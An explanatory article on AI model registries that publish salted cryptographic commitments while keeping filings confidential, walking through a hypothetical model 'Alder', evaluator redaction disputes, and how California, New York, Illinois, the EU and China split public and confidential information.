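# AI model registries that publish a cryptographic commitment and keep the details confidential

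## What a two-tier registry is and what a published commitment adds

An AI model registry is a list of AI models that developers must or may file with a public authority. In a two-tier registry, each entry has a public record, which anyone can read, and a confidential filing, which only the regulator or an approved auditor may see. The public record might give the developer's name, the model's name and a date, while the filing covers details such as the training method and data. The public record can also include a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes the confidential material without revealing it. Anyone can copy the string once it is published. If the developer later shows the confidential material to a regulator, a court or the public, whoever receives it can recompute the string and check whether it matches the published one.

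The most valuable hidden material is usually the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model. An invented model, Alder, with one trillion parameters (the individual weights) stored at two bytes each, would have two terabytes of weights, but a commitment to them would take up only 32 bytes.

### One entry, three readers

Suppose a hospital pays to use Alder over the internet. Its staff send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back, without ever holding the weights. The hospital has found Alder in the registry and wants to know that the registered model is the one answering its questions. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) points out that a company serving a model through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to call the model, can substitute a version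 that is cheaper to run. Users can't check this, and a drop in quality may be hard to spot by hand.

The same entry contains too little for a regulator to judge Alder. The regulator needs the training details, which are in the confidential filing: the data, the methods, the amount of computation, and the results of the developer's own tests. The commitment is also useful to the regulator, because a dispute may depend on whether the filing the regulator now holds is the one the developer made two years ago.

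The third reader is a competitor or a thief. A competitor wants the training details as much as the regulator does, while a thief would rather have the weights, since a stolen copy runs as well as the original and saves the whole cost of training. An Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require large developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

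No single public record can both let a hospital check which model it is using and keep the developer's secrets safe. If the developer published the weights, the hospital could have an expert run them and compare the answers with those from the service, but a thief could copy the model. Publishing only a name and a date would protect the developer's secrets but leave the hospital unable to check the developer's claims.

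### A commitment small enough to check by hand

A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from a file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns an input of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one of Alder's trillion parameters produces a completely different hash. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash.

A hash alone doesn't hide a value that can be guessed. Hash functions are public and fast, so anyone can hash each guess and compare the result with the published hash. Suppose the confidential filing records that three outside companies supplied training data for Alder, and the developer publishes the SHA-256 hash of the character 3, which begins 4e074085. A competitor could hash 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn and find the match on the fourth try.

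The remedy is a salt, a secret random number hashed together with the content. Let the salt be 12. The developer then proceeds as follows:

1. It writes the salt and the content side by side, 123, and computes the SHA-256 hash, which begins a665a459.
2. It publishes that hash in the registry and keeps the salt and the content to itself.
3. Later, when the time comes, it reveals both: the salt was 12 and the content was 3.
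4. Anyone who likes can put 123 into a SHA-256 calculator and compare the result with the published value.

The developer publishes a commitment, C = H(s ‖ m), where H is the hash function, s is the salt, m is the content, and ‖ means writing one after the other. Revealing the salt and the content is called the opening.

The commitment is useful because it is both *binding* and *hiding*. Binding means the developer cannot later open it to different content, because that would take a second input with the same hash. Hiding means the published value reveals nothing about the content. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write the general form as Commit(m; ρ), where ρ is a uniformly random value that serves as the salt. They define a commitment as binding if it is computationally infeasible to open it to two different messages, so the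 assurance from a hash-based commitment is only as good as the hash function.

The toy version fails on both counts. Two-digit salts and one digit of content allow only 1,000 strings, and a laptop can hash them all in an instant. A real salt of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is far too many to search. The string 123 also splits into a salt of 1 and a content of 23, so a developer free to choose where the salt ends could open the same commitment in two ways without finding any weakness in SHA-256. A registry therefore has to fix the length of the salt in advance.

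### Registration number, file hash, salted commitment

A model's registry "fingerprint" and its "ID" are different things, though people sometimes treat them as one. What an outsider can check depends a good deal on which one the registry publishes.

China uses registration numbers on a large scale. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed generative AI services, reports totals of 1,245 services filed by 31 October 2026 and 955 registered applications or features that call an already filed model. Live applications must display the model's name and its filing or launch number prominently or on the product's detail page, so users can look for them among the published entries. But the notice mentions no hash, and a number alone doesn't identify a particular file, so an operator could replace the model's weights and continue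 to display the same number.

A plain file hash ties the entry to a file. Anyone with a copy of the weights can hash it and compare the result with the entry, without asking the developer for anything. This is what a customer needs when the developer gives the weights away. The closest equivalent in current regulation is the "model authenticity" field in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Providers that distribute the model's files give evidence such as a secure hash, and those that offer the model as a service give a web address. The hospital uses the model as a service, and an address is weak evidence for it because the weights behind an address can change while the address stays the same. The hospital also wouldn't see the field, which is intended for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, who get it on request, and not for companies that build on the model. The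 form is part of a voluntary code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

If Alder's developer published a plain hash of the weights, without a salt, nobody could recover the two terabytes of weights by guessing, but anyone who already had a candidate file could check whether it matched. If Alder were an unaltered copy of a freely downloadable model, a rival could hash that model and expose the fact, which some would count as a benefit. But a buyer of stolen weights could also use the registry to confirm that they were genuine before paying.

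With a salt, nobody who lacks the salt can make either comparison, and that includes honest outsiders. Until the developer opens a salted commitment, outsiders can establish only that the 64 characters in the registry are the same as last year. For small items in the filing, such as the number of data suppliers, the developer can later open the commitment publicly and let anyone check it. Doing this for the weights would mean publishing them, so the developer will normally open that commitment only to a regulator or auditor. Outsiders must then rely on the regulator's or auditor's report or on a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden content is true and reveals nothing else about it.

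A commitment alone therefore cannot answer the hospital's question. Luck and colleagues discuss a close parallel, in which an insurer's claims model has passed an audit and customers want to know that the insurer still uses it. The commitment ties the insurer to one model, but someone still has to show that the answers come from that model. In Luck and colleagues' scheme, the insurer does this by attaching a proof to each answer. The registry provides a fixed reference for comparison. Without one, even an inspector in the developer's data centre could not tell whether the weights on the machines were the ones the developer had registered.

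### What a matching value establishes

If an opened commitment matches, that establishes only that the content has not changed since the commitment was made public. A scheme already in operation illustrates this limit.

Anthropic uses its models to find security flaws in open-source software, and it wants to put each finding on record before it can safely publish the details. On 2 November 2026, its disclosure ledger held 7,349 entries, each a hash of one finding's details (Anthropic, 2026). At first the public sees only the hash and a date. Once the software's maintainers have the report, the ledger also shows a status and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it normally shows the project, the type of flaw and the full document behind the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a reader can check an entry by downloading the document, computing its SHA-3-512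 hash and comparing the result with the published hash. The document's fields must be in sorted order with no spaces between them, because an extra space would change the hash. The listed fields do not include a salt, so confidentiality seems to depend on how hard it is to guess a detailed technical report. That is reasonable for long documents but would not be for a registry field with ten possible answers.

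The hash binds Anthropic to one version of a finding's details. If Anthropic edits them, the finding gets a new hash and a new entry, and the old hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. The same would hold for Alder. Any further training, however slight, changes the weights, so the old commitment no longer describes the model in use and the developer needs a new one.

Each entry's "date committed" is weaker evidence because it comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider can be sure of a date only if someone other than the company saw or stored the hash on that day.

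A commitment also does not show whether the content is true. Anthropic says that some of the findings it sent straight to maintainers without outside review may be false positives, and the hash of a mistaken report matches just as well as the hash of a correct one. When an outside firm later revises a severity rating, the site shows the new rating beside the sealed one, which records only what the assessor thought at the time. Likewise, Alder's developer could list three data suppliers in its filing when there were seven, commit to the filing, and open it years later, and the hash would still match. The commitment would prevent the developer from credibly claiming that it had filed seven all along, but someone would have to discover the other four by ordinary investigation.

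A list of hashes doesn't show whether a registry is complete. If a developer trained two models and registered only one, nothing in the list would reveal the omission. *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, which Garrity wrote for a security firm, noted that a known flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was missing from the ledger. Anthropic's page listed it by November. Garrity also counted ten findings that were still sealed after the company's stated 90-day window had passed. A commitment prevents a developer from passing off different details as the original ones, but it can't force the developer to reveal anything. If the developer loses the salt, or claims to have lost it, the regulator has a 64-character hash that it can't check against the details. Only a legal duty to disclose, backed by penalties, can deal with that.

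A hash of the weights identifies a model but does not show what the model does or whether it is safe. Even if the committed model passes an audit, it may still behave badly in use.

### Two lines of work that have yet to meet

Different people have made the case for registries and for commitments. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly argued that only the companies building large models knew what they were building, and that governments should start by finding out. They proposed requiring developers of models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then the most capable model, to describe each model’s size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The disclosures would be confidential to protect trade secrets,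 though the government could share other information with the public. Developers would keep the weights and training data. Penalties for deceptive filings would include removal from the registry.

Their third proposal, the most relevant to the hospital, would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, and would let customers ask a developer for evidence of registration. The proposal doesn't include a hash or commitment, so this evidence would only show that a model with a given name was registered. The hospital could confirm that Alder was registered and still not know whether the model it was using was Alder. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer proposal that Hadfield co-authored, also requires users to verify registration.

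The cryptographic research began separately, partly in arms control, where researchers proposed that states exchange sealed declarations of their weapons and open them piece by piece, and partly in work on auditing algorithms without exposing them. In the auditing work, Balan and colleagues describe almost exactly what a two-tier registry lacks: a company publishes a commitment to facts about its model, such as the set of training data, and later opens it to a regulator. They also reported in 2025 that nobody had yet built a system of linked proofs covering a model's whole life, from raw data to individual answers.

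The full design is still a proposal, but different people have built working parts of it for other purposes. Anthropic's ledger shows that commit-and-reveal works with thousands of entries. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a test environment in which regulators can check a model's behaviour while secure hardware keeps the weights hidden from them. On 10 November 2026, New York opened a portal where large AI developers must register by 1 January 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). The state laws in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). As of December 2026, no government registry appears to require a published commitment to a model's weights.

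## Deciding which facts each audience sees

A registry can publish a fact about a model in readable form or publish only a commitment to it. The developer can instead put the fact in the confidential filing, or keep it on its own premises and show it to an inspector who asks. A commitment does not store the fact itself, so the registry's designers must also decide whether the fact goes into the filing or stays with the developer.

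Organisations that handle AI companies' secrets already sort information in a similar way. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed, used at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Only the METR researchers directly involved see details of a company's unreleased models, and they refer to those models by codename. METR's levels depend on how sensitive a fact is, but the operators of a public registry also have to consider what outsiders would lose by not seeing it.

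### Three questions and an order of work

For each fact, a registry's designers should first ask who needs it and what they would do with it. McKernon and colleagues would leave out any information that the designers cannot clearly link to one of the registry's goals. The hospital needs to know whether Alder is still on the market before it signs a contract, and the regulator needs to know the amount of training computation so it can decide which rules apply. If nobody would act on a fact, the registry shouldn't collect it, because even a confidential copy can leak.

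The designers then ask who could misuse the fact and how much they would gain. Learning that Alder has one trillion parameters gives a competitor a hint about what to build, but the competitor still needs the data, computers and engineers to build it. A thief would gain more from the weights, because the model is already trained and needs only hardware to run.

Finally, whether a commitment would serve the public nearly as well as the fact itself depends mostly on when people need the fact. A commitment doesn't help a hospital that has to choose a model this week. It is much more useful for a description of the developer's security measures, which the public can do little with today. If someone steals the weights next year, a court may want to know what protections the developer had described beforehand, and a commitment would stop the developer from rewriting the description.

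With those answers, the designers can place each fact as follows:

1. Leave it out if nobody needs it.
2. Publish it in clear if people outside need it now and misuse would do little harm.
3. If misuse could do serious harm, look for a coarser version that is safe to publish, such as a range or a summary.
4. Put the full version in the confidential filing if the regulator will use it routinely. Leave it with the developer if the regulator will need it only occasionally, or if a second copy would be a serious danger in itself.
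5. Publish a commitment to the full version if someone may later need to prove what it said.

### Ten fields for Alder

The table applies these steps to Alder, assuming that the developer sells access to the model and does not give the weights away.

| Field | Who needs it | Who could misuse it | Would a commitment do? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Customers, courts, the regulator | Hardly anyone | No, people need a name to act on | Public, in clear |
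| Model name and version | Customers | Hardly anyone, once the model is on sale | No | Public, in clear |
| Status (on the market or withdrawn) | Customers | Hardly anyone | No, customers need it now | Public, in clear |
| Weights | Inspectors, occasionally | Thieves, who could run the model | Yes | Public commitment; weights stay with the developer |
| Parameter count | The regulator | Competitors | Yes | Public commitment; figure in the filing |
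| Training compute | The regulator, and outsiders checking which rules apply | Competitors | Only for the exact figure | Range in clear; figure in the filing, with a public commitment |
| Data sources | The regulator, copyright owners | Competitors | Only for later disputes | Broad types in clear; list in the filing, with a public commitment |
| Evaluation results | The regulator, customers, researchers | Attackers looking for weaknesses | Only for the full results | Summary in clear; full results in the filing, with a public commitment |
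| Security measures | The regulator | Thieves and spies | Yes | Public commitment; description in the filing |
| Data-centre locations | Inspectors | Saboteurs and spies | No, the public would rarely need them opened | Kept by the developer for inspection |

Some of these placements would change for a model whose weights anyone can download. Its parameter count would already be public, so hiding it in a filing would be pointless. The registry would also publish a plain hash of the weights instead of a salted commitment.

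The fields have to be sorted together, because some can be calculated from others. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose the developer trained Alder, which has a trillion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the registry published that total and the number of tokens, a competitor could divide the total by six times the number of tokens and recover the parameter count that the commitment was supposed to hide. The rule is less exact for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, but it would still narrow the range. The registry could avoid most of the problem by publishing only that Alder used more than 10²⁶ operations.

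People living nearby can see a data centre, so the sensitive fact is usually which model it holds. If the registry doesn't record that, the regulator avoids creating a list of targets, but inspectors must rely on the developer to tell them which building holds the model.

Evaluation results are the hardest field to assign to an audience. Customers want to know before they buy whether a model gives dangerous answers, and they can't learn that from a commitment. A full report might include the exact prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, which an attacker could reuse. A summary can leave those prompts out and still describe the tests and the severity of the failures. However, the developer would normally write that summary and has a reason to make the results sound better than they were.

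### A confidential registry with one public window

McKernon and colleagues considered most of the same fields in 2024 and proposed a more secretive design. Developers would have to register a model before giving the public access to it if the model passed any one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ training operations, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, or 10¹² parameters active while the model runs. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations would apply to models trained mainly on data from high-risk areas such as biological weapons, or able to make work in those areas easier. Alder would pass the compute threshold, but it would pass the parameter threshold only if it used all of its parameters at once.

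The filing would begin with the developer's legal name, address and contacts, the model's name and status, and which parts of the model are available to users. The developer would then report the total parameter count to within 10%, and the average number of parameters active in use. It would also report training compute, including later fine-tuning, to within 10% and the number of training tokens to within 5%. Finally, it would need to describe the architecture, meaning the model's internal design, in enough detail for an expert to tell it apart from similar models but not enough to copy it.

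Developers would also explain how they protect the weights, training data and source code. They would report the methods and results of any evaluations they ran, including successful attempts to get past the safeguards, though the registry wouldn't require particular tests. The remaining fields would cover what the model is for and how developers watch for problems after release. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year.

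The proposal's summary lists the provenance of training data among the fields, but the detailed recommendations include only the amount of data and its broad types, such as text or genetic data. Developers would not at first have to disclose their sources or the copyright status of those sources, because McKernon and colleagues expected strong resistance to this requirement that could delay the whole registry. They also left out the locations of data centres, which could help someone plan sabotage or espionage. They still asked for the total computing capacity of the machines and the name of any cloud provider.

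Only approved people within government would see the filing, at least initially. McKernon and colleagues argue that publishing model size, compute and training methods could help competitors and encourage developers to race one another, perhaps at the expense of safety. Publishing capability test results could show malicious users what a model can do and how to get round its protections. They also argue that a confidential registry would be quicker to set up because it would meet less opposition from AI companies and raise fewer legal questions about publication.

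The one exception is a public portal where anyone could search for a model and see whether its developer had registered it. Each model would have a unique identifier, and developers would receive digital certificates and a logo to display. McKernon and colleagues treat customers' duty to verify registration as the main means of enforcement, and customers couldn't carry out that duty without the portal.

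### Adding a commitment to that design

The proposal does not include cryptographic commitments. Adding them would leave the confidential filing unchanged, but the portal would show two more strings beside Alder's name, one committing the developer to the weights and the other to the filing.

The commitment to the filing would bind the government office as well as the developer. In the original design, only officials and the developer would know what the entry contained, so they could replace an embarrassing page without outsiders noticing. With a published commitment, an altered filing would no longer match the commitment. Each genuine update would need a new one, so outsiders would see that the filing had changed but not how. If the change came a week after a serious accident, a journalist or legislator would have a reason to ask about it.

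To spare developers work, McKernon and colleagues would group similar models into families. A new version would usually need only a name unless it was meaningfully more capable than the best model in its family, and they give 20% as an example of a meaningful increase. Commitments to the weights would suit this scheme less well, because every version on sale has different weights and would need its own commitment. The registry would have more entries, and competitors could see how often the developer releases new versions.

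The registry's rules should also state in advance that a difference between a filing and the model's weights is not evidence of fraud if it falls within the permitted margins. If the developer filed Alder's size as 1.05 trillion parameters, the regulator would accept the figure as being within 10%. The commitment to the filing would fix 1.05 trillion, while the commitment to the weights would fix a file with exactly one trillion. Anyone who later opened both commitments would find the difference.

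A commitment may help most with data sources. If resistance to filing a full list of them threatened to block the registry, the law could let the developer keep the list and publish only a commitment to it. A court hearing a copyright case two years later could order the developer to produce the list and use the commitment to check that it was the original. But until then no regulator would read the list, so a false or incomplete one would probably go unnoticed.

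### The case for secrecy

Developers spend heavily on work that others could copy cheaply if they knew how it was done. McKernon and colleagues describe training data as an important competitive advantage and expect companies to guard new architectures closely. This argument for confidentiality is strong for methods and data but weak for facts that give competitors little help. Developers also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. McKernon and colleagues note that companies avoid naming their data sources partly because disclosure could bring lawsuits and criticism. A copyright owner might reply that a registry should not protect that kind of secret.

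Secrecy also keeps useful information from attackers. A list of prompts that defeat Alder's safeguards helps criminals until the developer fixes the weaknesses, and a description of the security measures protecting the weights helps them until those measures change. But a government office can leak too. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. The breach is a good reason to leave the most dangerous material with the developer, because an intruder could steal far more from an office that had collected it from every company.

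Developers will probably also write less about their failed tests if they expect to see their words in a newspaper. A law can fine a company for leaving part of a form blank, but it is much harder to compel candour. McKernon and colleagues predict resistance to detailed disclosure. Their prediction is plausible, but they don't compare developers that filed publicly with developers that filed in confidence.

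### The case for openness

The main argument for openness is that if only the regulator can read the details, its failures may go unnoticed. It may have too few experts to understand what it receives, or it may come to depend on the companies it oversees, a problem known as regulatory capture. McKernon and colleagues argue that government should run the registry itself rather than outsource it, citing as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the US aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing to help certify its own aircraft. But the Boeing case involved a government regulator, and officials who rely on AI companies for expertise could face similar pressure.

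Public and confidential accounts of the same facts can diverge. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and kept a longer version private. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

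The difference mattered because the speed of AI research was one of the risks under discussion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, and considered it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

A 64-character commitment to the private version would have fixed its text in August, but it wouldn't have revealed the discrepancy. Someone had to read both versions and be free to describe the difference. A second reader, independent of both the regulator and the developer, could therefore provide much of the benefit of openness without the registry publishing everything, provided the developer couldn't stop that reader from publishing.

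### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

In autumn 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators argued over who should decide which findings become public. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. A coalition of evaluators that includes METR responded with a letter, reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), that set conditions including freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's own assessors.

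The private negotiations were more difficult. BNN Bloomberg's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a Reuters exclusive dated 13 October, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators work, and another would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. A third person, who knew of earlier dealings with the companies, said such arguments are hard to settle because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence of how risky its model is.

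Some facts, such as training compute, are both commercially sensitive and relevant to safety, so no procedure can sort them into only one of those categories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly because it is commercially sensitive. McKernon and colleagues want regulators to have the compute figure because it helps them judge how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be.

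Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions during October. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises Reuters as reporting that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. It is less clear how OpenAI's talks ended.

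Anthropic's talks with METR ended in a compromise. On 15 October, the company announced that METR would have employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero reported that Anthropic would have no veto over the conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). But the company could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

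The first major report under this arrangement appeared three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

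Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's central estimate was about twice the earlier rate of improvement, and that 1.3 or three times the earlier rate would also be unsurprising. With a range that wide, an outsider would want to examine the evidence, but readers did not get most of it.

People also disagree about how much outsiders should trust METR's word. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and holds no power over Anthropic that the company can't withdraw. METR took no payment for the October assessment, but evaluators can depend on companies for more than money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good working relationships with companies affected how it designed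 that project. Other evaluators do depend on the companies for money. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's report. With a government registry, the law could instead let the regulator decide and require the developer to justify each cut. The evaluator could also publish a commitment to the unredacted report on the same day as the public version. A court or a later regulator could then confirm which evidence the evaluator had relied on, even if the company and the evaluator were by then in a dispute. Until such a check, readers would have to trust the evaluator's account of what was removed.

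## How existing laws divide public and confidential information

In California, New York and Illinois, a developer decides what to redact from a safety document before publishing it, and no official has to approve the redactions. In the EU and China, officials can demand the full documentation, but the public sees only a few facts that the law or the regulator has selected.

### California's five-year rule

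California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Alder, at 1.2 × 10²⁶, would qualify. A large developer, meaning one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report containing the release date, the intended uses, and a summary of the risk assessments and their results.

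The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, though the law doesn't specify when that period begins.

No one is assigned to review the redactions. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if a published document doesn't comply, but would first have to suspect that the developer had redacted too much, without seeing what was removed. The list of violations doesn't include failing to keep the unredacted information. The Attorney General might argue that a redacted document complies only if the original still exists, though a court could disagree.

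*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the law generally trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The law also trusts companies to make redactions, but it does not name anyone to verify them.

Some information goes to the state but not to the public. Under California law, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis. The office now receives only a summary, so even with confidential access, it depends on the developer's choice of what to include.

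Developers also have complaints about the law. Andrea Martinez points out in a law review article that the right to redact covers only published documents. Developers often license confidential material from other companies under non-disclosure agreements, and those companies could sue them for breach of contract if the material appears in a report to the state.

### What New York removed from its law

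New York first passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act. Under the original bill in the New York State Senate, a large developer had to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, with the date of every revision, while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division as the offices entitled to unredacted versions.

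Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and adopted California's redaction rule almost word for word, including its five-year period. The bill gives officials no express right to see the unredacted documents.

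The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does create a register. A large developer must file a statement with its business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and renew it every two years. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details. The statement has no field for a model, so the hospital could find Alder's developer on the list but not Alder itself.

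Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

The amendment could still lead to a fuller registry, because it allows the state office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency. The office might be able to require by regulation a commitment to each unredacted document, without new legislation.

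New York's office may also pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan's reason is that serious risks can arise before a model reaches the public, since companies often run more advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. New York can exempt a shared report from its own public-records law but can't change the receiving state's law, so before sending anything it would need to know that the other state could keep the report confidential.

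### An auditor in Illinois

Illinois's law also lets an auditor see the unredacted documents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a statement much like New York's from 1 January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Starting a year later, developers must also publish a risk framework and hire an auditor. The auditor must have access to the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

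The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor who thought a redaction unnecessary could report it as a breach. But the audit report goes to the developer, which publishes it "with appropriate redactions" and sends the state the same redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) describes these redactions as left to the developer's discretion. The developer might also redact the auditor's criticism of a redaction, although it would have to be able to justify doing so.

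If officials ask for the audit report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but must keep other unredacted information for only five years.

An auditor who can't keep copies will have trouble showing, two years later, which version of a document they read. The report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so it could include a hash of each document, though the Act does not require this.

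### Europe and China

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models they are built on. A company that used Alder to build a tool for prioritising emergency patients would have to register the tool as a high-risk system in an EU database. The entry would name the provider and the system, state the system's purpose and status, and briefly describe how it works. In a 2024 review of AI registries, Convergence Analysis thought the database would serve mainly as a contact directory.

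Most of the database is open to the public. Entries for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Few entries are due soon. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

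Alder itself would come under the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Its developer must publish a summary of the training content. It must also keep technical documentation covering the training process and test results, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. The public never receives this documentation, so there is no redaction step. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, request only what they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it. Under the voluntary code of practice, developers should keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This would produce a better record than California's rule, though only officials could consult it.

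China began with a registry of recommendation algorithms. Convergence Analysis describes rules from 2021 that required certain providers to file their name, field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. Interim measures issued in 2023 extended filing to generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Their providers submit a security assessment and documents such as data-labelling rules, blocked-keyword lists and test questions. The public notices give only facts such as the service's name, the company, the filing number and the date. Officials can ask the provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and must keep any trade secrets they learn confidential.

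| Law | What the public gets | What officials or auditors get | Who redacts and who reviews | How long the full version must last | Could an outsider detect a later change to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Risk framework; a report on each model | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports | Developer redacts; no named reviewer | Five years | No |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same, plus a list of large developers | The same as in California | Developer redacts; no named reviewer | Five years | No |
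| Illinois | The same as in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Auditor: unredacted documents. State: redacted audit report, risk summaries, incident reports | Developer redacts; auditor can object but not overrule | Five years; for the audit report, deployment plus five years | No |
| EU, high-risk systems | Database entry, unless it is in the restricted section | Restricted entries; technical documentation on request | No redaction step; the Act sets the public fields | Ten years | No |
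| EU, general-purpose models | Summary of training content | Technical documentation on request | Developer writes the summary; AI Office can check it | Ten years, under the voluntary code | No |
| China, generative AI services | Service, company, filing number, date | Security assessment and supporting documents | Regulator chooses what to publish | No period in the 2023 measures | No |

The last column is the same in every row because none of these laws requires anyone to publish a value computed from the confidential version. The secure hash in the EU's documentation form comes closest, but it identifies the model, not the documentation. Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models. This makes the summaries easier to compare with one another, but not with the assessments behind them.

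### When the law treats information as secret

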